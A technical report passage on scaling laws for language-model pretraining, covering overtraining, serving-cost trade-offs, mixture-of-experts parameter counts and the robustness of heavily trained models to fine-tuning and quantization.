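Kricheli and colleagues derived a test of whether a planned set of ratios is varied enough to separate the penalties. They applied it to 24 published designs, and 13 failed. DeepMind's experiments, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably. A design with ratios from 10 to 60 and another with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 both failed. To check the theory, they trained about 1,900 small models. In 97 percent of comparisons, laws fitted to varied ratios predicted the loss of unseen models better than laws fitted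 to runs at twelve fixed ratios.

Most of the failing designs missed the threshold by less than a factor of four. Kricheli and colleagues take this to mean that the fits are still useful but determine the split poorly. Their own models had at most 77 million parameters, so it is uncertain how large the problem is for frontier models. The result is mostly reassuring for the square-root rule, since the study behind the rule is among those that passed. It casts more doubt on later claims that the best ratio is much higher or lower than 20, when those claims come from a narrow set of ratios.

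The form of the equation is uncertain too. Chinchilla's formula adds the two penalties together, while in Kaplan's they interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both and compares the result with Chinchilla's formula on public collections of training runs. In one collection, the combined formula's error was less than half of Chinchilla's when predicting runs with more tokens than those used in the fit, but almost the same for the runs furthest from the fitted ones. A formula that fits better within the range of the experiments can therefore be little help in predicting a model thousands of times larger.

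### Recipes that need less compute

In September 2026 the American start-up Magic announced a training recipe that reaches a given loss with far less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that one of its models matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about one fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of roughly $500,000. The comparison uses loss per byte of text, so differences between tokenizers do not affect it. The reduction in compute ranged from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems.

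Such a gain could reduce the need for text greatly or not at all. If each new token were worth 50 of the old ones, a developer could reach the same loss with a fiftieth of the data. If instead each parameter were worth 50 of the old ones, the model could be 50 times smaller but would need just as many tokens. Magic attributes its gain to tens of changes in the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data selection, so the reduction in data probably lies between these extremes. If tokens and parameters improved equally, the data needed would fall by a factor of about seven, the square root of 50.

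This saving applies to a developer who only wants to match the old loss. With equal improvements, a developer who keeps the old budget and aims for a lower loss would still want the same number of tokens. Magic later trained a model with ten times more compute. Greater efficiency therefore makes it possible to match a 33-trillion-token model with less text, but it doesn't by itself give the largest developers a reason to use less.

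The factor of 50 may not hold at other scales either. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little or not at all in small runs but increasingly help in large ones. Magic found that many changes that helped tiny models did nothing for big ones.

OpenAI's results suggest that pretraining has recently improved quickly at the frontier too. In November 2026, the company's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from 13 of these models that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven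 times as fast.

Steady growth in compute would not produce such a bend. When a developer splits compute optimally, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.18). Fivefold growth in compute each year then removes about a quarter of the remainder, so the yearly improvement gets smaller. OpenAI must have increased compute unusually fast, improved its recipe, or both. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that it did both. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the accumulated research gains and a series of larger runs within a few months. If that is right, the recent pace is partly due to catching up and should not last.

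Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with Anthropic's loss curve, which has also fallen over time. Neither curve can be converted into a token count, because many combinations of parameters, tokens and training recipe lead to the same loss. For example, OpenAI's curve would be consistent with either a large increase in training data in 2026 or a larger model trained on the same text.

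## Why developers train small models on extra data

A developer trains a language model once but may run it on trillions of tokens of users' requests, and each token takes computation in proportion to the model's size. A smaller model trained on more text than the compute-optimal rule gives can therefore use less computation across training and use. For example, to serve 10 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's quality, the model that needs the least total computation has about half of Chinchilla's parameters and 2.7 times its training tokens. Reinforcement learning adds to the advantage of small models because the developer must generate large amounts of text with the model before releasing it.

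### What overtraining means

Overtraining means training a model on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. An overtrained model that sees mostly fresh text keeps getting better at predicting new text, but it improves less than a larger model would have with the same compute. In overfitting, by contrast, a model learns the details of its training text so closely, usually after many passes, that its loss on new text starts to rise.

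Researchers give the degree of overtraining either in tokens per parameter or as a multiple of the compute-optimal ratio, and the two are easy to confuse. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that Meta trained Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio. But Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which is about 286 tokens per parameter, or only about 14 times the recommended 20.

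How much extra text a developer needs to reach a given multiple of Chinchilla's ratio depends on what else stays the same. The table shows three ways to raise that ratio from 20 to 100, with losses calculated from the scaling formula using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

| Held constant | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Chinchilla itself) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.973 |
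| Model size | 70 billion | 7.0 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.940 |
| Training compute | 31 billion | 3.1 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.980 |
| Loss | 36 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 1.973 |

Raising the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold at a fixed model size takes five times the tokens and five times the compute. At fixed compute, the model has to shrink as the dataset grows, so the number of tokens rises only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and the number of parameters falls by the same factor. Villalobos and colleagues assume fixed compute when they project how overtraining would affect the demand for text.

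When the loss is fixed, the number of tokens has to be calculated from the loss formula. Matching Chinchilla's loss with half the parameters takes about 2.5 times the tokens and 29 percent more training compute. A company that sells access to a model is mostly interested in this case, because it uses the extra training compute only once and then halves the cost of every token it serves.

### Adding the cost of serving

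Meta's researchers said they built the first LLaMA models small partly to make them cheaper to serve. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated how to reach a given loss with the least total compute, counting both training and users' requests, whereas DeepMind had looked for the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute.

Training costs 6N operations per token. Serving does not adjust the parameters, so each token that a user sends or receives costs only 2N. For D training tokens and S served tokens, the lifetime total is

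$$6ND + 2NS$$

and the developer picks the N and D that make this as small as possible while still reaching the chosen loss.

The argument assumes that pretraining loss is a good measure of quality and that the loss formula holds at ratios far above 20 tokens per parameter, where it may overstate the value of extra text. It also assumes that two models with the same loss attract the same number of requests, although Sardana and colleagues note that a smaller model might attract more because it answers faster. Finally, the developer needs enough text for the longer training run and has to forecast demand before training starts.

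Sardana and colleagues prove that the problem has no general algebraic solution, so they solve it numerically. Their equations do give a condition that the best model must satisfy:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \left(1 + \frac{S}{3D}\right)\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With no served tokens, this is the compute-optimal condition. The added term, S/3D, is serving compute divided by training compute. If a model will use as much compute in service as in training, the left side should be twice βB/D^β. That means training a smaller model on more text, which increases the size penalty and reduces the data penalty.

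Solving this for Chinchilla's loss, again with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, gives very different models at low and high demand:

| Tokens served | Best model | Training tokens | Training compute | Serving compute | Total | Total with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 71 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.1 × 10²³ | 6.0 × 10²³ | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| 10 trillion | 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 7.8 × 10²³ | 6.9 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
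| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

At 100 billion served tokens, serving uses so little of the total compute that Chinchilla is close to the best choice. At 10 trillion, the 35-billion-parameter model uses 26 percent less total compute than Chinchilla. It needs 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP more for training but saves 71 billion operations on each served token, so it uses less compute overall after about 2.6 trillion tokens. OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words a day across all its models in early 2024, a rate that would reach 2.6 trillion tokens in about 20 days. At 100 trillion served tokens, the best model has about 620 training tokens per parameter and uses 60 percent less total compute than Chinchilla.

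The savings in Sardana and colleagues' examples are usually smaller. To match the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, they recommend training a 41.6-billion-parameter model on 7.9 trillion tokens, which saves 12 percent. They used DeepMind's original constants, which already give about 60 training tokens per parameter when serving is ignored, so shrinking the model and adding more data saves less.

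Forecasts of demand will often be wrong, but a mistake in either direction raises compute use by a moderate and similar percentage. A developer who trains the 35-billion-parameter model and then finds no users has used 32 percent more compute than training Chinchilla would have taken. A developer who trains Chinchilla and then serves 10 trillion tokens uses 36 percent more than necessary. Halving the forecast to 5 trillion tokens raises the best size only from 35 to 41 billion parameters.

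### Costs in dollars

Counting operations understates the cost of serving a model. A processor can read all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it must write an answer one token at a time, and it spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with cloud rental prices, assuming that processors run at 50 percent of peak speed during training and while reading prompts, but at 1 percent while writing answers.

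The best model size and amount of training data depend heavily on whether a developer minimises operations or dollars. For example, a developer might want the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expect to serve 5 trillion tokens. Training a 16.4-billion-parameter model on 3.3 trillion tokens would minimise operations, saving 16 percent, whereas training an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 12.1 trillion tokens would minimise dollars, saving 58 percent.

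The 1 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for a busy service, which can process many users' answers together. It comes from a 2022 paper led by Reiner Pope, who gave it as a low extreme. In an April 2026 lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Pope guessed that generating text is about 30 percent as efficient as training. At 30 percent, the cheapest model in dollars would still be smaller than the one that minimises operations, but by much less.

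### When demand depends on price

A developer with a cheaper model can also lower its price and attract more customers, which the lifetime-cost calculation ignores. Villalobos and colleagues include this effect in a model of a developer that maximises profit. It sells I tokens at a price P each, and its profit, with costs measured in compute, is

$$I(P - 2N) - 6ND$$

Training and serving share a fixed compute budget, so 6ND + 2NI has to equal that budget. Demand depends on quality and price:

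$$I = I_0\, L^{-r} P^{-h}$$

L is the part of the loss that training can reduce (the size penalty plus the data penalty). The exponent r sets how strongly customers respond to better quality, and h sets how strongly they respond to price. If h is 1, customers spend the same total amount at any price. If h is above 1, as Villalobos and colleagues assume, a lower price raises total spending.

Their results range from no overtraining to a great deal:

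| Response to quality (r) | Response to price (h) | Most profitable ratio, as a multiple of compute-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | about 1 |
| 7 | 2 | about 5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | about 100 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and rising with compute |

Without the compute budget, the most profitable price is a fixed multiple of the serving cost, and the profit from serving is proportional to N^(1−h). Halving a model's size without losing quality raises that profit by 7 percent if h is 1.1, doubles it if h is 2, and multiplies it by 2.6 if h is 2.4. A developer whose customers barely react to price therefore has little reason to pay for the extra training.

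Villalobos and colleagues did not measure either exponent. They set the minimum for r at 7 because profit should grow with training compute and they took L to fall as C^(−0.15). They also use Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, with which L falls slightly faster, as C^(−0.18), and the minimum would be closer to 5.6. They chose fivefold overtraining as a reasonable assumption for their forecasts, but the model allows almost any figure up to 100. The model is mainly useful for showing that the best amount of training text depends on the market as well as on the scaling law.

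### Text generated during training

In reinforcement learning, a model with N parameters generates many attempts at each problem, which takes 2N operations per token, the same as serving. Training on the attempts takes another 4N, but developers may discard some first, so the average is between 2N and 6N operations per generated token. A smaller model reduces the computation for both generation and training. The developer also decides how much reinforcement learning to do, so it can estimate this part of the demand without forecasting what customers will want.

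Pope estimated the combined effect using the rule of thumb that when one cost rises as another falls, their sum is often lowest near the point where they are equal. Pope therefore assumed that developers spend about the same on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving, which implies roughly similar numbers of tokens in each. A frontier model that serves 50 million tokens a second for two months handles more than 200 trillion tokens. If it has 100 billion active parameters, its compute-optimal dataset would be 2 trillion tokens, so Pope concluded that such models may be overtrained by a factor of about 100.

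Every input to this estimate is a guess, as Pope said, and the rule of thumb is only partly right. In the worked case above, training and serving cost about the same at 10 trillion served tokens, but at 100 trillion the best model uses two and a half times as much compute in service as in training. The loss formula gives another way to use the same guesses. If 100 billion active parameters is the cheapest size for a model that serves 200 trillion tokens, the formula gives these amounts of training text:

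| Costs included | Training tokens | Multiple of compute-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, counted in operations | 34 trillion | 17 |
| Serving at 30 percent of training's efficiency | 76 trillion | 38 |
| The same, plus 200 trillion tokens generated in reinforcement learning | 120 trillion | 60 |

A factor of 100 is therefore high but not absurd, if developers do generate that much text in reinforcement learning. The newsletter SemiAnalysis, in an article that discusses OpenAI's 2025 model o3, described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning would also have had little effect on the best model size.

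Customers can also use extra computation to have a model try the same problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 10 percent of the time has a 94 percent chance of at least one success in 27 attempts, while a better model that is right 30 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance in two attempts.

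Roberts and colleagues added the number of attempts to the scaling law and fitted it to 106 models with between 5 and 901 million parameters. They set the number of attempts by dividing a fixed serving budget by twice the number of parameters, so smaller models got more attempts. In one comparison, each model received 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model with about 3,100 training tokens per parameter succeeded 49.9 percent of the time with 27 attempts per question. A 455-million-parameter model near the compute-optimal ratio had about two attempts per question and succeeded 27.3 percent of the time.

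The best overtrained model also scored highest on the other seven tests, and the advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks. But the scoring counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, and in practice someone or something has to pick out the right attempt. A program can do that for many coding and mathematics problems, but it is much harder for an essay or medical advice, so the result supports overtraining specialised models more than general ones. All the models were also tiny by commercial standards.

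### Distillation and other ways to serve cheaply

Besides using extra text, developers can get a good small model through distillation, in which they first train a large model and then train a smaller one to imitate it. The small model can train on text the large model writes or on the probabilities the large model assigns to every possible next token. After "So long and thanks for", ordinary training text shows only that "all" came next, while the probabilities also show that "the" was nearly as likely. The small model can therefore learn more from each token and may need fewer of them.

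Distillation requires an existing large model and extra computation to get its probabilities. This takes two operations per parameter of the large model for each token, while ordinary training takes six per parameter of the small model. If the large model has more than three times as many parameters as the small one, computing its probabilities therefore takes more operations than ordinary training of the small model. Distillation makes most sense for a developer that needs the large model anyway or can use it to train several small ones.

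Developers probably use both methods together. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated from speeds and prices that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil attributed the smaller sizes to heavy demand after ChatGPT, which favoured overtraining, and also to the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, distillation, longer reasoning before answers and machine-written training text. A closed model's small size and low price are therefore only weak evidence that its developer used an unusually large dataset.

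Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to limit serving costs, because they use only some of their parameters for each token, though all of them must be held in memory. This may be why the strongest open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters but are still fairly cheap to run.

Erdil also argued that a small model may lose track over long texts or miss complex patterns, and that a larger model is therefore a better use of a generous serving budget. He gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation of frontier models would be larger than GPT-4. For a developer trying to build the best possible model with a given training budget, the compute-optimal ratio is still the better guide, which is one reason flagship models tend to be less overtrained than the small ones released alongside them.

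### Combining growth in compute and in the ratio

Overtraining raises the growth rate of datasets only while the ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising. Since C/6 equals N × D, multiplying it by D/N gives

$$D^2 = \frac{C}{6} \times \frac{D}{N}$$

The yearly growth factor of D is therefore the square root of the growth factor of compute times that of the ratio. Epoch AI puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. Together they give

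$$\sqrt{5 \times 3.1} \approx 3.9$$

With a constant ratio, the result would be 2.2. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put compute growth at 4 to 5 times a year, which would make the combined rate 3.5 to 3.9.

The figure of 3.9 is only a rough estimate because the two rates come from different sets of models. The compute rate covers the largest models since 2020, many of them closed, while the ratio comes from open-weight models since 2022. If the ratio rose more slowly in closed models, their datasets grew more slowly than 3.9 times a year. Compute estimates for recent models may also include reinforcement learning, which adds to C without adding pretraining text.

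The relation holds exactly for growth rates fitted to a single group of models. In a regression on 32 open-weight models in Epoch AI's table, from May 2022 to July 2025, the ratio grew by a factor of 3.2 a year and tokens by a factor of 4.3. Those two rates imply that compute grew by a factor of 5.7 a year. Using rates from different groups therefore did not distort the answer much for these years.

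A larger problem is that some of the rise in the ratio reflects undertrained early models rather than overtraining. BLOOM and GLM-130B, two of the earliest models in the group, had only two or three tokens per parameter, far below the compute-optimal 20. Leaving them out lowers the growth of the ratio from 3.2 to 2.4 times a year. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in compute, that implies token counts growing 3.4 times a year instead of 3.9. When compute grows and token counts stay flat, as disclosed counts largely have since Qwen3, the extra compute goes into more active parameters and the ratio falls.

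## How far models are overtrained and where the gains end

By mid-2025, developers of open-weight models were training on roughly 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times Chinchilla's ratio, and some 2026 models were trained on more than 2,000. For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio depends on whether one counts active or total parameters. Extra text still lowers the loss at these ratios, but by less and less. Some small, heavily trained models have also become harder to fine-tune or compress, though newer experiments suggest that the learning rate matters more than the amount of text. Overtraining probably explains between a quarter and two fifths of the growth in open-weight token counts since 2022, and growth in compute explains most of the rest.

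### The trend in open-weight models

Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. Epoch AI's table lists 37 models from March 2022 to July 2025 and gives a ratio for 33 of them. A line fitted to those 33, excluding Chinchilla, which DeepMind never released, rises from about 14 tokens per active parameter in mid-2022 to about 470 in mid-2025.

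Few models determine where that line ends. Only two of the models with a ratio are from 2025, Kimi K2 at 484 and EXAONE 4.0 32B at 438. The six before them are from late 2024, and their ratios range from 135 to 554. The median of all eight is about 320, or 16 times Chinchilla's ratio.

The table omits closed models, as well as Gemma, Qwen3, Llama 4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. These omissions probably make the typical ratio of tokens to parameters look too low, because developers often train every size in a family on the same text, which gives the smallest models the highest ratios. Meta trained Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 405B on almost the same number of tokens, so the smaller model's ratio is nearly 50 times higher.

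*DeepSeek-V4* gives the parameter counts for two of the 2026 models below. The active parameter count for Yandex's AliceAI comes from the "A3B" in the model's full name.

| Model | Training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Total parameters | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 39 | 405 billion | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 8 billion | 1,900 | 8 billion | 1,900 |
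| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 400 | 671 billion | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 | 1.6 trillion | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2,500 | 284 billion | 113 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 23 billion | 660 | 375 billion | 40 |
| AliceAI 80B | 17.5 trillion | 3 billion | 5,800 | 80 billion | 220 |

### Active or total parameters

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of training tokens to active parameters is 34 times Chinchilla's, but its ratio of tokens to total parameters is almost exactly the same as Chinchilla's. Sources differ in which count they use. For DBRX, the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a personal web page about open-weight models, divides by total parameters and lists 91 tokens per parameter, while Epoch AI's main figure, based on active parameters, is 333.

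In Epoch AI's sample, the ratio of training tokens to parameters grew by a factor of 3.2 a year when counting active parameters, but only 2.4 when counting total parameters. Among the sample's 26 dense models, for which the two counts are the same, the ratio grew by a factor of 3.7 a year, so the move to mixture-of-experts models did not create the trend.

Active parameters determine the computation per token, so they are the right count for estimating compute. There is also a theoretical argument for using them. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper limit on a model's error in which the part due to limited data is proportional to active parameters divided by training examples. A separate term accounts for the error from learning which experts to use.

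The argument for counting total parameters is that inactive experts still store information. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on a 125-billion-token corpus. Adding experts always lowered the pretraining loss and improved results on trivia and common-sense questions. Results on grade-school mathematics problems improved up to a point and then got worse, peaking at about 20 tokens per total parameter. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answer time changed this pattern.

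Several large open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2, are close to 20 training tokens per parameter. But the experiment used 125 billion tokens, so that ratio also corresponds to a model of about 6 billion parameters, and the results don't clearly separate a best ratio from a best size. Active computation also mattered, since models that used more of it per token were better at mathematics than others with the same pretraining loss.

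A more direct test is to find the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters for different numbers of experts. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted a scaling law to more than 280 training runs of models with up to 5 billion total parameters. The ratios below are calculated from their optimal model sizes and token counts. The last column assumes that a 32-expert model of their design has about 20 times as many total parameters as active ones.

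| Training compute (FLOP) | Dense model, tokens per parameter | 32 experts, tokens per active parameter | 32 experts, tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 5.7 | 37 | 1.9 |
| 10²¹ | 5.1 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 4.7 | 11 | 0.6 |

If either count were a perfect substitute for a dense model's parameters, its column would show the same tokens-per-parameter ratio as the dense one. At the largest budget, the ratio for active parameters is 2.4 times the dense ratio, while the ratio for total parameters is about one-eighth of it. The active count is therefore the better guide for large models, provided that a mixture-of-experts model gets more than 20 tokens per active parameter. Even the dense optimum in these experiments is about 5 tokens per parameter rather than 20, which again shows how much the ratio depends on the setup.

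Multiplying Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter by the factors in this table, 2.4 to 6.5, gives an optimum of 48 to 130 tokens per active parameter. By that standard, DeepSeek overtrained V4-Pro by a factor of 5 to 14. This estimate is rough because V4-Pro was trained with nearly a thousand times the largest compute budget in the table, and its experts are designed differently.

### Diminishing returns from extra text

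The loss of overtrained models is predictable, at least up to 32 times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. For *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Samir Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. A law they fitted to five small models, only one of them overtrained, predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 percent. Training the five small models took 300 times less compute than training the larger one.

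Their law rewrites the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute, C, and the ratio of tokens to parameters, M. It assumes that the exponents for model size and data are equal:

$$L = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

The exponent η is half the exponent in the Chinchilla formula, or about 0.18. Overtraining changes only the bracketed term, which is smallest at the compute-optimal ratio. More compute therefore reduces the loss at the same rate at any ratio, but an overtrained model needs more compute than a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss. It needs about 4 percent more at twice the optimal ratio, 2.7 times as much at 32 times the optimal ratio, and 5.5 times as much at 100 times.

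When a model's size is fixed, each doubling of its training data lowers the loss by less than the previous one. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model has a predicted loss of 2.155 after 160 billion tokens, which is 20 per parameter. Doubling the tokens lowers the loss by 0.037. After 15 trillion tokens the predicted loss is 2.021, and another doubling lowers it by only 0.007.

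Even with unlimited training text, this model's loss would fall only to 1.99, above the 1.97 that the formula gives for Chinchilla. By the same formula, no model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss, no matter how long it was trained. The formula's constants reflect text and training methods from 2022, so better text or methods could produce lower losses than these, but more text alone could not.

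Loss is an indirect measure of what a model can do. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error over 17 tests to within 3.6 percent for the overtrained model. Their predictions for individual tests were much less accurate, missing by up to 82 percent for a larger, compute-optimal model. Gadre and colleagues did not examine whether the benefits of overtraining last through fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant.

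### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They took several public checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of the open model OLMo-1B and fine-tuned them to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Its results matched those of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

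Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the loss was only 2 or 3 percent. The loss appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models are less prone to the loss at the same ratio.

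The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer, and past some point the damage outweighed the benefit of the extra text. Fine-tuning had the same effect on several tasks, even with the best learning rate for each model.

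Their mathematical model of a simple two-layer network suggests a reason. The network learns features of its data in order of strength, and each new feature gives the noise something else to damage. If σₙ is the strength of the nth feature, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise, learning that feature changes the loss after the noise by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

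This is positive once σₙ is smaller than 2dγ². From then on, learning weaker features makes the disturbed network worse. Smaller changes to the parameters postpone that point, but they also limit how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem is partly avoidable. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute it to the fall in the learning rate during pretraining. They measured how strongly a small random change to the parameters altered a model's predictions, a property related to sharpness. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. Forgetting during fine-tuning rose at the same point. Low learning rates during fine-tuning reduced forgetting. Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with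 models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and acknowledge that their evidence does not prove that the falling learning rate is the cause.

The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues' small models became more sensitive when trained on more text, even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. Watts, Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, found the same pattern in models of 20 to 150 million parameters (*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026). They reduced it by training toward parameter values where small changes do little harm. After 192 billion tokens of pretraining, a 60-million-parameter model trained this way forgot 80 percent less when fine-tuned on code.

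The method roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step, but it also helps when used only near the end of training. Watts and colleagues applied it for 50 billion tokens to a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion. This reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 percent compared with the standard recipe.

### Compression to low precision

Developers often compress a finished model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory and makes the model faster to run. Going from 16 bits to 4 leaves each parameter in a group with only 16 possible values, so the compressed model makes slightly worse predictions.

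Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that the damage grows with the amount of training text. They pretrained 465 models in all, with 30 to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens. For models trained at 16 bits and then compressed to P bits, the increase in loss followed

$$\delta = k\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}$$

where k and the three γ's are fitted constants. The exponents for D and N were similar, so the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter. It also rises exponentially as the number of bits falls. At high ratios and low precision, more pretraining made the compressed model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 compressed checkpoints and projected the damage to models trained on 100 trillion tokens, though the main set of models in its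 experiments had seen only 300 billion.

As with fine-tuning, later work attributes more of the damage from quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision) to the learning rate. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized checkpoints from six open model families, with up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage barely changed over about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply as the rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model and ended its training at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, and the damage was about the same at each point when they lowered the learning rate in the same way.

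Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original learning-rate schedule, the damage from compression again grew with the amount of training text. With a constant rate and a short decay at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one. The study is better evidence about large models than the earlier projections because it includes checkpoints with trillions of training tokens. It suggests that compression need not put a fixed limit on training data.

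Developers can also prepare a model for low precision during training. DeepSeek did this for the V4 models, whose experts store their parameters in 4 bits, even though V4-Flash was trained on 2,500 tokens per active parameter. Before any fine-tuning, V4-Flash beat the older and larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests. Changes to the architecture probably contributed, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the extra text, but it shows that a model trained at such a high ratio can still be strong. V4-Flash still trails V4-Pro on knowledge, as expected if knowledge depends on total parameters.

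Pretraining in low precision could increase the demand for text. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) treats low precision in the parameter updates as a reduction in the effective amount of data. If each token counted as 0.9 of a normal one, for example, a run would need 11 percent more tokens to compensate.

### The share of data growth due to overtraining

Token counts grow with the square root of compute and the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters. Among the 32 open-weight models in Epoch AI's sample, token counts grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. If the ratio had stayed constant, they would have grown by a factor of only 2.4. The rising ratio therefore accounts for about 40 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

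That figure includes the recovery from undertrained models such as BLOOM. Starting from Chinchilla avoids this problem:

| Model | Tokens, as a multiple of Chinchilla's | Factor from more compute | Factor from a higher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 | 2.1 | 11 |

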